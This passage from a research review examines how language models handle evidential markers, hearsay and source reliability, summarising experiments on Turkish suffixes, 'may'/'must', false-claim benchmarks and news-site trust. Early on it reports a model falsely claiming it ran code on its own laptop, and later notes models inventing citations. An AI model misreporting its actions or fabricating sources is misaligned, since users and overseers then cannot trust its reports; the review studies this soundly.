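| Inference | Inference | The starting points are usually reports too |
| Unsupported generation | None; closest to mistaking imagination for memory | The text can be as fluent as a well-supported answer |

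Nothing in the table matches direct perception. The closest equivalent is a live result, such as the output of code the model has just run. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, compares two ways of producing the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". A calibrated instrument may produce it, with logs that would expose a mistake, or a text-only model may produce it because such numbers are typical of lab reports. The words and their truth conditions are the same, but only the instrument's reading depends on the sample.

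Language models sometimes claim first-hand evidence they don't have. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 sometimes said it had run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Tariana speaker who used the visual marker for something they had never seen would make the same kind of false claim.

Nearly everything a text-trained model knows comes from what others have reported. A single "reported" marker would be useless because it would apply to almost every sentence. It would be more useful to track who made each claim, how that person knew, and who was copying whom. Much of this information is in the text itself. For example, "I measured it" and "I heard it" are both reports, but they rest on different evidence.

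Relying on reports also limits what source tracking can achieve. Someone who hears from a friend that it is raining can look out of the window and adjust their trust in the friend. A text-only model can only compare sources with other sources, and Krestnikov's results suggest that this works poorly against a consistent falsehood.

Training on text can still help a model be truthful, because text from careful sources reflects other people's measurements and corrections, which Reynolds describes as an inherited constraint. But once training ends, new facts can't reach the weights. If a bridge reopened an hour ago, the model can learn this only from a search tool or a user. Bengio and colleagues would also label the training data, recording direct measurements, executed computations and proofs as facts and nearly everything else as somebody's claim.

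### Objections

Accurate attribution can spread falsehoods. The sentence "According to a popular blog, the vaccine causes infertility" may describe the blog correctly and still leave readers worse informed, because people tend to accept reported claims. *Truthful AI* describes a similar case where a company spokesperson sincerely repeats something that colleagues know to be false. The company has arguably lied even though the spokesperson has not.

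Attribution is not enough by itself, because a model that names its sources without estimating whether a claim is true may mislead even if it never says anything false. The model should also use its record of sources to form that estimate, and give it along with the attribution, as in "A blog says so, but large trials found no such effect."

Another worry is that a model can attribute a claim to a source instead of checking it. A coding assistant might write "according to the documentation, this function returns a list" when it could have run the function. The model may also invent the source, because it can produce a plausible citation from the pattern of other citations. On Reynolds's account, a claim is open to correction only if something can compare it with the facts, and naming a source does not make that comparison.

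A named source gives a checker somewhere to start, but it helps only if someone checks. Attribution is probably easier to score than accuracy, so developers who reward attribution could end up with more citations and less checking.

One objection is that a well-calibrated model might not need to record its sources. A model is calibrated if, for example, 56 percent of the claims it rates as 56 percent likely are true. Once it has used a report to arrive at 56 percent, it could discard the report and keep only the number. This objection is correct for a single question with no further evidence.

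A model that keeps only the probability of a claim lacks the information to update it correctly when more evidence arrives. Suppose the probability is 0.56 and a second document makes the same claim. If the second document is independent, the probability should rise to 0.79, and if it is a copy, the probability should stay at 0.56. If the original source turns out to have made the story up, the probability should go back to 0.3.

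Calibration also doesn't show that a learner can tell which claims are true. In the worked example, a learner that ignored every report and always answered 0.3 would be perfectly calibrated across the 1,000 claims. There is little evidence so far that models combine reports well without help. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that language models were confident and accurate when given correct evidence, but responded inconsistently when the evidence conflicted.

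## Do models understand the words that mark hearsay and evidence?

To allow for the weakness of a report, a model has to recognize that it is reading one. Usually the only sign is a word or phrase, such as "reportedly", "I heard that" or "must". A model needs to choose a suitable marker when it writes, and to adjust its confidence in a claim when it reads one. It could do one of these well and the other badly, and researchers have mostly tested them separately.

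### Choosing a suffix in Turkish

Turkish speakers have to choose between the past-tense suffixes *-DI* and *-mIş*, and Karakaş and Şimşek tested whether trust in a source affects that choice. Participants supplied the last word of sentences like "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". Every sentence named an outside source, so the information was always secondhand and only its reliability varied. The trusted sources included the Official Gazette and a hospital notice board, and the doubtful ones included an anonymous Telegram group and a passer-by. Other participants rated how credible the sources were, and the researchers revised or removed items where the ratings did not differ as intended.

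Seventy-five native speakers living in Turkey gave 3,000 answers, half of them for each kind of source.

| Source | *-DI* | *-mIş* | Other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted | 727 | 347 | 426 |
| Doubtful | 548 | 509 | 443 |

The odds of *-DI* over *-mIş* were 727 to 347 (about 2.1) with a trusted source and 548 to 509 (about 1.1) with a doubtful one, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.95. Karakaş and Şimşek report ratios of 1.86 when they also accepted two-word answers and 2.03 when they compared only sentences with matching content. Their tests treat all the answers as independent, although each person gave 40 of them, so the true margin of error is wider than reported. The effect is probably large enough to remain clear despite the wider margin.

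The Turkish speakers were therefore using the suffix partly to show commitment. Even when the source was gossip, they used *-DI* in about half of their usable answers. This fits the neutral analysis of *-DI*, although Karakaş and Şimşek say their results do not settle that debate. Since either suffix is acceptable in these sentences, the test is whether a model, like the human participants, uses *-DI* more often when the source is trustworthy.

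Karakaş and Şimşek gave ten models 200 such sentences, three times each, in three formats. The first format asked for the missing word, the second asked for a past-tense word, and the third offered two finished verbs, one with each suffix. The models were fairly small (32 billion weights at most), and several had extra training in Turkish. The table shows five of the models. Each cell gives how many percentage points higher the share of *-DI* was for trusted sources than for doubtful ones, followed by the share of usable answers.

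| Model | Open blank | Past tense requested | Choice of two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-27B | +9.6 (64.5%) | +13.4 (96.0%) | +12.6 (96.5%) |
| Gemma-2-9B, Turkish version | +6.9 (47.2%) | +2.2 (91.0%) | +16.0 (100%) |
| Orbita | −14.0 (40.3%) | +18.1 (22.0%) | +7.0 (100%) |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.7 (24.7%) | −3.2 (32.5%) | +4.0 (100%) |
| GPT-OSS-20B, tuned on Turkish astrology | −20.4 (11.3%) | −9.7 (27.5%) | +10.9 (99.5%) |

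The equivalent rise for people was about 16 points, and 71 percent of their answers were usable. Only Google's Gemma-3-27B came fairly close to this in all three formats, but it used *-DI* far more than people did. When asked for a past-tense word, it chose *-DI* in 85 percent of usable cases with doubtful sources and 98 percent with trusted ones.

With the open blank, Orbita, a Turkish model, used *-DI* more for doubtful sources than for trusted ones (p = .018), the opposite of the expected pattern. This is weak evidence of a real reversal, because Karakaş and Şimşek counted three nearly identical runs of each sentence as separate results and did not correct for testing several models at once. In the other two formats, Orbita's difference was in the expected direction.

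The format made a large difference. Asking for a past-tense word almost doubled the usable answers from the Turkish Gemma-2, while Trendyol-LLM-7B gave no usable answers in either of the first two formats. Offering two options solved that problem, but Trendyol then always chose *-mIş*, and Novus-7B chose *-DI* at least 98 percent of the time for both kinds of source. The *-DI* form was always the first option, so these models may just prefer the first or second option rather than a particular suffix.

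In the two-option format, no model's shift remained statistically significant after correction. Karakaş and Şimşek conclude that people and models differ clearly, partly because most models scored only 50 to 58 percent when *-DI* counted as correct for trusted sources and *-mIş* for doubtful ones. But the human answers also score only 58 percent by this rule (1,236 of 2,131 usable answers). The human effect is statistically clear because people gave far more answers than each model, which answered 200 sentences.

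So the gap is real for most of these models, which were inconsistent across formats, but it looks much smaller for Gemma-3-27B.

### "May" or "must", "know" or "believe"

English has no such suffixes, so Li and colleagues tested eight open models from 2024 on words that show how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion. Four of the models had 7 or 8 billion weights, and the other four had 70 or 72 billion.

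In the first experiment, the models read 150 short stories. In a typical one, someone hides a toy in a red, green or blue box. If the story rules out red and green, the toy "must" be in the blue box, but if it rules out only red, the toy "may" be there. The models chose between the two kinds of word, and each story contained all the information they needed.

Plain accuracy is misleading here, because a model that always answers "must" gets half the questions right. Li and colleagues therefore also report paired accuracy, which gives credit only if the model answers both versions of a story correctly. A model that always answers "must" scores zero on this measure, and one that guesses at random scores about 25 percent.

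The second experiment used 30 stories about false beliefs. In each, one character puts an object in a container, and another moves it without the first knowing. The models chose "know", "believe" or "doubt" to complete eight statements about where the object was, where it is now and what each character thinks. The statements came in pairs, with "doubt" correct for one and a more confident verb correct for the other.

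| Model | "May"/"must": accuracy | Paired | "Know"/"believe"/"doubt": accuracy | Paired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-7B | 51.2% | 2.4% | 56.9% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 45.1% | 41.9% | 16.1% |
| Llama3-8B | 55.1% | 11.8% | 41.3% | 28.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 55.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2-72B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.3% | 90.7% | 60.8% | 46.4% |
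| Llama3-70B | 79.6% | 59.1% | 62.1% | 40.3% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 91.1% | 82.2% | 72.8% | 54.2% |

Three of the four small models had a paired accuracy well below chance on "may" and "must", which means they mostly gave the same answer whatever the evidence. All the large models did much better. Li and colleagues didn't test people, but Qwen2.5-72B came close to the 97 to 100 percent that adults scored on similar tasks in an earlier study.

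Models were better at "must" than at "may", which is more worrying than the reverse. Saying the toy must be in the blue box when it could be in the green box claims too much, whereas saying it may be in the blue box when it must be there is true but weaker than the evidence allows.

The models did worse with the verbs, especially on statements about what a character believed. Li and colleagues also counted how often a model got all eight statements about a story right. Six of the eight models, including Llama3.1-70B, never did, and the best did so for 5.6 percent of stories. With its accuracy of 72.8 percent, Llama3.1-70B would have gotten all eight right for about 8 percent of stories if its mistakes were independent, so it probably kept failing on the same kinds of statement.

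I put less weight on this experiment than on the first. The right choice between "may" and "must" follows from the story, but reasonable people might disagree about whether to say they "know" or "believe" what a character thinks. Without human answers to the same questions, we can't rule out that some of the models' errors are just disagreements with the researchers.

The wording of the question had only small and inconsistent effects in both experiments, unlike in the Turkish results. That may be because Li and colleagues always gave the models a short list of answers, while two of the Turkish formats had them supply a word themselves.

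### Early work on markers in prompts

A model that chooses suitable markers may still ignore them when it reads. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), an early study of this, added 50 phrases to trivia questions and let the model complete the answer. For example, "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "I think it's", "I'm certain it's" or "Wikipedia says it's".

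GPT-3 was less accurate after phrases that expressed certainty than after phrases that expressed doubt, averaging 40 percent and 47 percent respectively. Factive verbs lowered accuracy the most. On one set of questions about capital cities, "We realize it's" cut accuracy to 14 percent, although many other phrases led to perfect scores. Phrases that mentioned a source improved accuracy in three of the four question sets. GPT-4 showed the same pattern with smaller differences, scoring 82.0 percent with evidential phrases and 79.9 percent without them.

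Zhou and colleagues looked for an explanation in the Pile, a public collection of training text. In its posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, phrases such as "I'm sure" were more than twice as common in questions as in answers, while those such as "It could be" were about twice as common in answers. People asking for help might write "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people replying are often politely tentative. The models may have learned which phrases tend to come before correct answers without learning what the phrases mean.

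This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from word counts alone. It also shows a weakness of the method. The model was completing somebody's sentence, so the marker was part of the model's own answer. To find out how a model treats a report, researchers have to give it the report as information and ask about something else.

### "You learned" and "someone said"

In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) presented the same new information in two ways. The materials came from δ-SNLI, a dataset in which each item has a short scene, a conclusion about it, and extra sentences that make the conclusion more or less likely. In Jhang's example, wet ground and people holding umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes that less likely.

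The model first estimated the probability of the conclusion from the scene alone. In separate conversations, it estimated the probability again with an extra sentence, introduced either by "Here is something else you learned" or by "Someone said that". Jhang measured how far the estimate moved in the direction that the dataset's human annotators had marked as correct. If *p*₀ is the first estimate, *p*₊ the estimate after a strengthening sentence and *p*₋ the estimate after a weakening one, the directional movement is

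*s* = ½[(*p*₊ − *p*₀) + (*p*₀ − *p*₋)] = ½(*p*₊ − *p*₋).

Suppose a model's first estimate is 60 percent, and it changes to 80 with the strengthening sentence or 30 with the weakening one. Those are changes of 20 and 30 points, so *s* is their average, 25, and the first estimate cancels out.

Jhang tested 13 models, two of them with two different settings each, for a total of 15 configurations. Two configurations used 240 pairs of sentences and the others used 120. With "you learned", every configuration moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 points. With "someone said", 13 configurations moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less. Of the other two, gpt-oss-120b moved 0.9 points less and Qwen3.5-4B moved 0.6 points more, but both differences could be chance.

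Jhang also counted how often an estimate moved the wrong way, and compared the two wordings on this measure in seven configurations.

| Configuration | Movement after "you learned" | Reduction after "someone said" | Wrong-way moves, "learned" → "said" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 14.6% → 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% → 22.1% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% → 11.7% |
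| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% → 19.2% |
| claude-sonnet-5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% → 12.5% |
| gemini-3.8-flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 6.2% → 9.2% |
| gemini-3.8-flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% → 7.9% |

Reporting made wrong-way moves more common in all seven. Someone who only trusted the report less would move a shorter distance in the same direction, so Jhang concludes that reporting also changes the direction. Jhang suggests two explanations. The models may have learned that people who choose to add "someone said" often doubt the claim, as Faller suggests for languages in which the reportative is optional. Or they may be reasoning about why somebody would say such a thing instead of about its content.

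Some individual items support this. One scene shows two college football players in a game, and the weakening sentence says the players are ten years old. Gemma 4 26B's estimate fell from 80 percent to 0 when it "learned" this, but rose to 100 percent when "someone said" it. Rejecting the remark is sensible, since ten-year-olds don't play college football, but that doesn't clearly explain why the model became more confident.

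Random variation probably accounts for some of the increase in wrong-way moves. The estimates came from separate conversations, and when Jhang repeated the same prompt, the two small local models' answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average. If a report makes the true movement smaller, the same amount of noise will send more estimates the wrong way. Noise is a weaker explanation for gpt-6.1-sol, whose answers differed by only about 2 points.

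Models also differed in which sentences produced the reduction. In OLMo-2, almost all of it came from strengthening sentences, which raised the model's estimate by 14.4 points when stated but only 4.7 when reported. In gpt-6.1-sol, it came mainly from weakening sentences, which lowered the estimate by 24.7 points when stated and 16.5 when reported. Giving gemini-3.8-flash more time to reason did not change the size of the reduction.

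There is some evidence that the models' estimates are less certain after a report. In another part of the experiment, Jhang asked for five estimates with a weight for each. In the five configurations that ran commercial models or gpt-oss-120b through command-line tools, the estimates were 6 to 11 percent more spread out after a report than after the same information stated as fact. The two small local models did not show this. Jhang came up with the comparison after seeing the results, so it needs repeating.

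Nobody knows how large the discount should be. The dataset records only the direction in which a sentence should move the estimate, and Jhang has no human estimates for comparison. Under the Jeffrey rule described earlier, if the new information was unlikely beforehand, the movement after a report should roughly equal the movement after a stated fact multiplied by the chance that the report is true. gpt-6.1-sol moved 19.9 points after a report and 25.3 after a stated fact, which implies about a 79 percent chance that an anonymous remark is true. The figure for claude-sonnet-5.5 is 86 percent. Both seem reasonable for everyday remarks about a scene, but they would be far too high for gossip about a celebrity.

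Jhang worked alone and tested only one wording of each kind. Because "learned" is a factive verb, meaning it presupposes that what follows is true, the comparison is not simply between hearsay and a plain statement. A sentence with no introduction would be a useful third condition.

### Nineteen ways to state a falsehood

Jhang's scenes left room for doubt, so new information could reasonably change the answer. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested a harder conflict, in which a user says something that the model already knows is false. Their benchmark, EoBench, takes 3,462 facts, replaces each with a false version, and expresses that in 19 ways. This gives 65,778 items. Three of the 19 concern the source of the claim:

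- authority: "According to the World Factbook, the capital of France is London."
- belief report: "My brother believes the capital of France is London."
- hearsay: "I've heard that London is the capital of France."

The other forms vary the speaker's certainty, the grammar or the tone. They include "might", "definitely", questions, commands, sarcasm and the way an adult talks to a small child.

After each sentence, Du and colleagues asked the model in separate questions whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. A model followed the context if it said no to Paris and yes to London, and followed its memory if it did the reverse. Asking both questions guards against models that tend to say no to everything. The researchers left out facts that a model got wrong without the misleading sentence. If *C* is the number of times the model followed the context and *M* the number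 of times it followed its memory, then

context-following rate = *C* / (*C* + *M*).

They ran 18 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and analysed 16, excluding two that had learned too few of the facts. For each model, they ranked the 19 forms by how often the model followed them, then tested whether each form's average rank differed from what random shuffling would produce.

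Appeals to authority ranked significantly higher than chance, so the models were more likely to accept a falsehood that came with an official source. Belief reports and claims with "might" ranked significantly lower than chance. Neither hearsay nor plain statements differed significantly from chance, so there is no clear sign that "I've heard that" made the models more cautious than a bare assertion. But the test compared each form with a random ranking, not with the plain statement, so it could easily have missed a modest discount like the one Jhang found.

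The result for belief reports is encouraging, because "believes" is non-factive and the models seem to have treated it that way. The result for authority is more mixed. A reader should normally give the World Factbook more weight than a stranger, but the model had only the user's word that the claim came from the Factbook, and it did not. As in Koev's example about Jill, a reader can doubt both whether the source made the claim and whether the source is right. A model that can correctly name the capital of France has good reason to doubt that the Factbook made this claim. Zhou and colleagues warned about the same problem in 2023, since their helpful "Wikipedia says" was also an invented attribution.

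Some of the other results show that following the context is not always a mistake. "Suppose London is the capital of France" also ranked significantly high, but a model that then answers yes to "Is London the capital of France?" may be going along with the supposition, as the user probably wants. The same could be true of commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France". The benchmark cannot distinguish between a model that has accepted a claim and one that is only answering as if it were true.

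Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false claims less often than smaller ones, and instruction-trained models generally followed them less often than their base versions. Qwen3-8B was an exception, as its instruction-trained version followed the context 18.1 percentage points more often. In several families, larger models also differed more in how they treated different kinds of expression, which suggests that the wording affected them more. But every claim in EoBench is false, so a model that always ignored users would get a perfect score. A version that included some true claims new to the model would test whether it can also accept a well-sourced correction.

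### How far the results go

These experiments show that many models respond to markers of evidence, but inconsistently. The better large models chose well with "may" and "must". Most models moved less after "someone said" than after "you learned", and they resisted "my brother believes". But only one of the ten models came close to the human pattern in all three Turkish formats, and "I've heard that" had no clear effect in EoBench. A model that had fully learned what hearsay markers mean should not depend so much on the format of the question.

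None of the four studies separates the kind of evidence a speaker has from the speaker's commitment to the claim. In the Turkish sentences the information was always hearsay, and only trust in the source varied. Li and colleagues varied the strength of the evidence but did not include hearsay. Jhang's two wordings differ in both respects, because "learned" hides the source and also implies that the claim is true. EoBench has separate categories for source and certainty, but it tests them only on claims the model already rejects. A better test would keep the speaker's confidence the same and vary only whether they saw something, worked it out or heard about it. Languages such as Tariana and Eastern Pomo mark these differences, but models have probably seen very little text in those languages.

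These studies also leave out the largest models. None of them tested the choice of markers on a model with more than 72 billion weights, and EoBench stops at 30 billion. Only Jhang included recent commercial models, and its Anthropic and Google models came from the companies' mid-sized or smaller lines. None of the four studies included GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or Kimi-K2.6. Results from smaller models may not predict how these models behave, because *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) found that all four models can identify which of two sources has the better record but differ greatly in how much that record affects their answers.

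## Do models give more weight to reliable sources?

Recognising hearsay helps a model only if it can also tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Suppose a civil registry gives one date of birth for a woman and an anonymous social media account gives another. To resolve this well, a model has to identify which source gave which date, judge which source is more reliable, and use that judgement in its answer. A failure at any step can lead to the same wrong date, so researchers need a separate test for each.

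### Recalling a track record and using it

Zhang and colleagues ran such tests on 13 models with 500 invented scenarios. In one scenario, a trusted record shows which cabinet a binder was in at 10:00, and observers report where it was at 12:00. The model picks which of two cabinets the evidence favours for 14:00. The text also shows how each observer did in eight earlier cases. Good observers were right in seven and poor ones in four, which is no better than guessing between two answers.

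Every question went to the model in a fresh conversation, so it could not build on its earlier replies. To see whether the models used the records, the researchers had two observers disagree, one supporting answer A and the other answer B, and then swapped their records:

effect of the record = P(model chooses B when B's observer has the better record) − P(model chooses B when A's observer has it).

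A model that ignores the records scores 0, and one that always sides with the better observer scores 100 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues do not label either answer correct, but Bayes' rule gives a rough benchmark. If both answers start equally likely, the odds in favour of the better observer are (7/8 ÷ 1/8) ÷ (4/8 ÷ 4/8), or 7 to 1, so a model that has to choose should side with that observer. Eight cases are a short record, though, and the 10:00 entry gives a model some reason to think the binder stayed where it was.

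The table shows results for six of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The question about original observations also asked how complete the evidence was.

| Model | Traces messages to the original observations | Identifies the better record | Effect of swapping the records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100% | 99.5% | 0.0 |
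| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.4% | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 99.2% | 100% | 73.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100 |

Models that can recall a track record do not always use it. Qwen3.8-27B almost always identified which observer had done better, but its answers did not change in response to the record. Failure to identify the better observer doesn't explain this, because the record's effect on the similar Qwen3.5-27B was still only 0.7 points in scenarios where it had identified that observer both times.

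Recall was also weaker than the table suggests. Qwen3.5-27B ranked unequal records correctly 99 percent of the time, but gave both exact counts in only 54.5 percent of cases. It never identified equal records as equal.

Another part of the study gave both observers the same record and varied three things, making eight versions of each scenario. The record was either 7 of 8 or 4 of 8. The current evidence identified the object either fully or only in part, as when a photograph cuts off half of a label. Two messages came either from separate observations or from the same one. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to the share of answers choosing B.

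| Model | Better records | Clearer evidence | Separate observations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 94.3 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4.3 | 48.7 | 12.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.7 | 8.7 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.9 | 9.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.8 | 2.5 | 8.7 |

This design can't show whether a model favors the better of two sources, because the sources are equally good, but it does show how much a model relies on the sources' records and on their independence. GPT-5.4 barely used the records and responded strongly to independence. GPT-6 Sol did the reverse, which is not necessarily a fault. Observers who do no better than guessing add no information, however independent they are, and one observer who is usually right may be enough to settle a choice between two answers. Claude Opus 4.7's behavior is harder to defend, because independence affected its answers more when the records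 were poor than when they were good.

Some experiments tell the model how accurate a source is. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models follow a source more often as its stated accuracy rises. But *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) found that one Gemma and one Qwen model responded strangely to low stated accuracies on multiple-choice questions with four options. If a predictor is right with probability *r* and its errors are spread evenly over the other three options, its answer should multiply the odds of that option against any other by 3*r* / (1 − *r*). At 25 percent accuracy this factor is 1, so the prediction gives no information, and at 0 percent it is 0, which rules the option out. Both models still moved substantially towards the predicted answer in both cases, and they moved further at 1 percent than at 5 percent. Seeing an answer named seems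 to make the models favour it somewhat, whatever the text says about the source.

### Real news sites

Outside such experiments, a document rarely comes with its author's track record, so a model must rely on what it already knows about the source. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 132 real news sites, 13 models and about 670,000 trials. The researchers asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a particular site had given a different figure, and asked again. The site's figure was the true answer multiplied by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. Each site's reliability score combined several published sets of ratings. The researchers chose equal numbers of sites at each combination of popularity and reliability to separate the effects of the two.

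The study starts from three rules, which it calls axioms:

- **Source discernment:** a model should change its answer more for a more reliable source.
- **Truth discernment:** it should change its answer more when the claim is closer to the truth than its own first answer was.
- **Correct defence:** it should not give up a correct answer.

If *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the model's answers before and after the claim, *C* is the claim and *T* is the truth, then

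size of update: Δ = |*P*₁ − *P*₂|

improvement on offer: *I* = |*P*₁ − *T*| − |*C* − *T*|.

For example, Africa has 54 countries. If a model's first answer is 50, a source that gives 53 offers an improvement of 4 − 1 = 3, and one that gives 40 offers 4 − 14 = −10. Source discernment is the rank correlation between Δ and the source's reliability, and truth discernment is the rank correlation between Δ and *I*. Both range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

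| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.025 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.029 | 0.16 | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.043 | 0.09 | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.032 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 on source discernment. Newer models were generally better at truth discernment and at defending correct answers, but not at weighing sources, where GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o.

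Across all the models, updates had a correlation of 0.07 with a site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. Ashkinaze and colleagues say that models rely on popularity about twice as much, which is accurate, but neither had much influence. Squaring the correlations shows that popularity accounts for about 0.5 percent of the variation in the ranking of updates, and reliability for about 0.1 percent.

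One possible explanation is that the models discounted the user's report of what the site had said. To test this, the researchers told GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini that a web search had confirmed the attribution, or presented the claim as a search result. Neither change made a significant difference.

The design probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. A model that is confident in its answer has good reason to ignore every site, and the models kept their answer in about 48 percent of trials, which pulls source discernment towards zero. A model also can't follow the rule about correct answers directly, because it can only go by its confidence. Still, a system that used reliability whenever it was unsure should have scored well above 0.06.

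Ashkinaze and colleagues also tested whether the models misjudged the sites or failed to act on their judgements. In one version, the model rated the site's reliability before answering. Its ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones, so it could partly distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones. Its updates correlated at 0.46 with its own ratings, although it was instructed to update in line with them. Information is therefore lost both in rating the sites and in applying the ratings, and knowing more about news sites would fix only the first problem.

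### Invented sources and repeated claims

A model's response to a real newspaper may reflect that paper's politics or readership. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this problem by inventing both the sources and the facts. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, two tables about a fictional person, place or organisation that differed in one detail. For example, a model might have to choose between two dates of birth for a woman named Sarah Kim, one from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights and the other from a made-up social media user.

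Schuster and colleagues define a source preference as the change in the model's answer when the sources appear:

preference = P(answer A, with sources) − P(answer A, without sources).

The researchers presented every pair of tables in both orders, because many models favour one position. All 13 models favoured information with a source over information marked as having none. The overall order was government, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users, and 11 of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and accounts with more followers. The preference for higher circulation disappeared when the researchers relabelled the figure as an article ID, so large numbers alone did not cause it.

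When the prompt allowed the reply "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it, even for conflicting tables with no sources. Only Qwen2.5-32B gave it more than half the probability in that case.

Repeating the less trusted claim was enough to make models prefer it. The researchers tested one government table against social media in three ways and measured how far the average preference moved from a baseline with no majority or repetition.

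| Social media side | Average change | Which side the models favoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points | social media |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 points | social media |
| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | government |

The models gave a great deal of weight to how many times the text appeared and hardly any to how many people made the claim. As in the earlier worked example, the second copy adds no evidence. People have a similar weakness, the illusory truth effect, in which hearing a statement again makes it seem more accurate.

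Zhang and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern in scenarios that state where each message came from. Repeating a message changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 2 points, and having another person pass on the same observation changed them by about 6 more. Replacing that copy with a separate observation changed them by a further 59. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 3, 1 and 75. Claude Opus 4.7 distinguished less clearly between these cases, at 17, 10 and 27. Repetition may therefore influence models less when the text makes the copying obvious, although these models are also newer than the ones Schuster and colleagues tested.

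A model's stated preferences between sources also don't always match its behaviour. Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, without giving them a conflict to resolve. They tested 13 models on 15 kinds of comparison, for a total of 195 cases. In 139 cases, the stated preference matched the direction of the model's behaviour and was stronger, but in 38 it was significantly the opposite. For instance, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B favoured younger people over older ones when resolving conflicts, but favoured older people when asked directly. A company that checks its model's judgement of sources only by asking about it could easily be misled.

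### Prompts and training as remedies

Prompts can fix some of these failures, but each prompt usually fixes only one. In the news-site study, asking for a reliability rating first raised source discernment from about 0.03 to 0.089, which is still very low. Asking the model to check whether its first answer was correct helped it keep correct answers, and step-by-step reasoning improved two measures related to truth. A prompt that described Bayesian updating improved source discernment but made the models change their answers too readily and abandon more correct ones.

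Zhang and colleagues had more success when they repeated the relevant facts just before the question. For Qwen3.5-27B, this raised the effect of swapping records from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the same facts by source made no further difference, but adding a general rule about weighing reliability, evidence quality, independence and timing raised the effect to 64.4. With the same prompting, the effect reached 65.0 for Qwen3.6-27B. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, it never exceeded 0.6, even though the rule made the model more sensitive to independence. For the two larger models, much of the problem was that they didn't apply information they already had.

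A warning about repetition worked less well. Schuster and colleagues told models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence them. This weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases it did not restore the original order.

They then tried fine-tuning on Gemma-3-4B, one of their smallest models. A frozen copy of the original model served as a teacher, and the training pushed a student copy to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice:

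loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The left-hand term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the right-hand term penalises it for responding to repetition. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 to 9.6 points, or 79 percent, in conflicts between a government source and an unsourced table. The model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the government source. The remedy also worked on government and social media sources, although the training examples contained only newspapers and named individuals.

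This is a promising result from one small model, but the training has a drawback. It teaches the model to disregard repetition, not to work out whether two reports are independent. It is sensible to ignore a second identical table, but a model that treats all agreement as copying makes the opposite mistake and ignores a second witness too.

### Is trusting institutions good judgement?

When a model has only the names of sources, favouring a civil registry over an unknown account on a date of birth is a reasonable guess. The experiment by Schuster and colleagues can show that models make this guess, but not that they make it for good reasons. The sources in the experiment have no track record, and the government agencies always suit the subject. The results would therefore be the same whether a model's choice was based on what registries do or only on a learned association between official-sounding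 names and correct answers.

The researchers do not recommend the ranking they found as a standard. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but point out that lobbyists can capture institutions and that members of marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the official account. They add that expertise matters too, citing a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The models, by contrast, rank newspapers above individuals.

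The news-site results suggest that models' preference for newspapers is mostly a habit. If it came from newspapers' tendency to be accurate, models should also favour accurate newspapers over inaccurate ones, and they barely do. Popularity is a sensible proxy for reliability when the two are correlated, but they were not correlated in that experiment.
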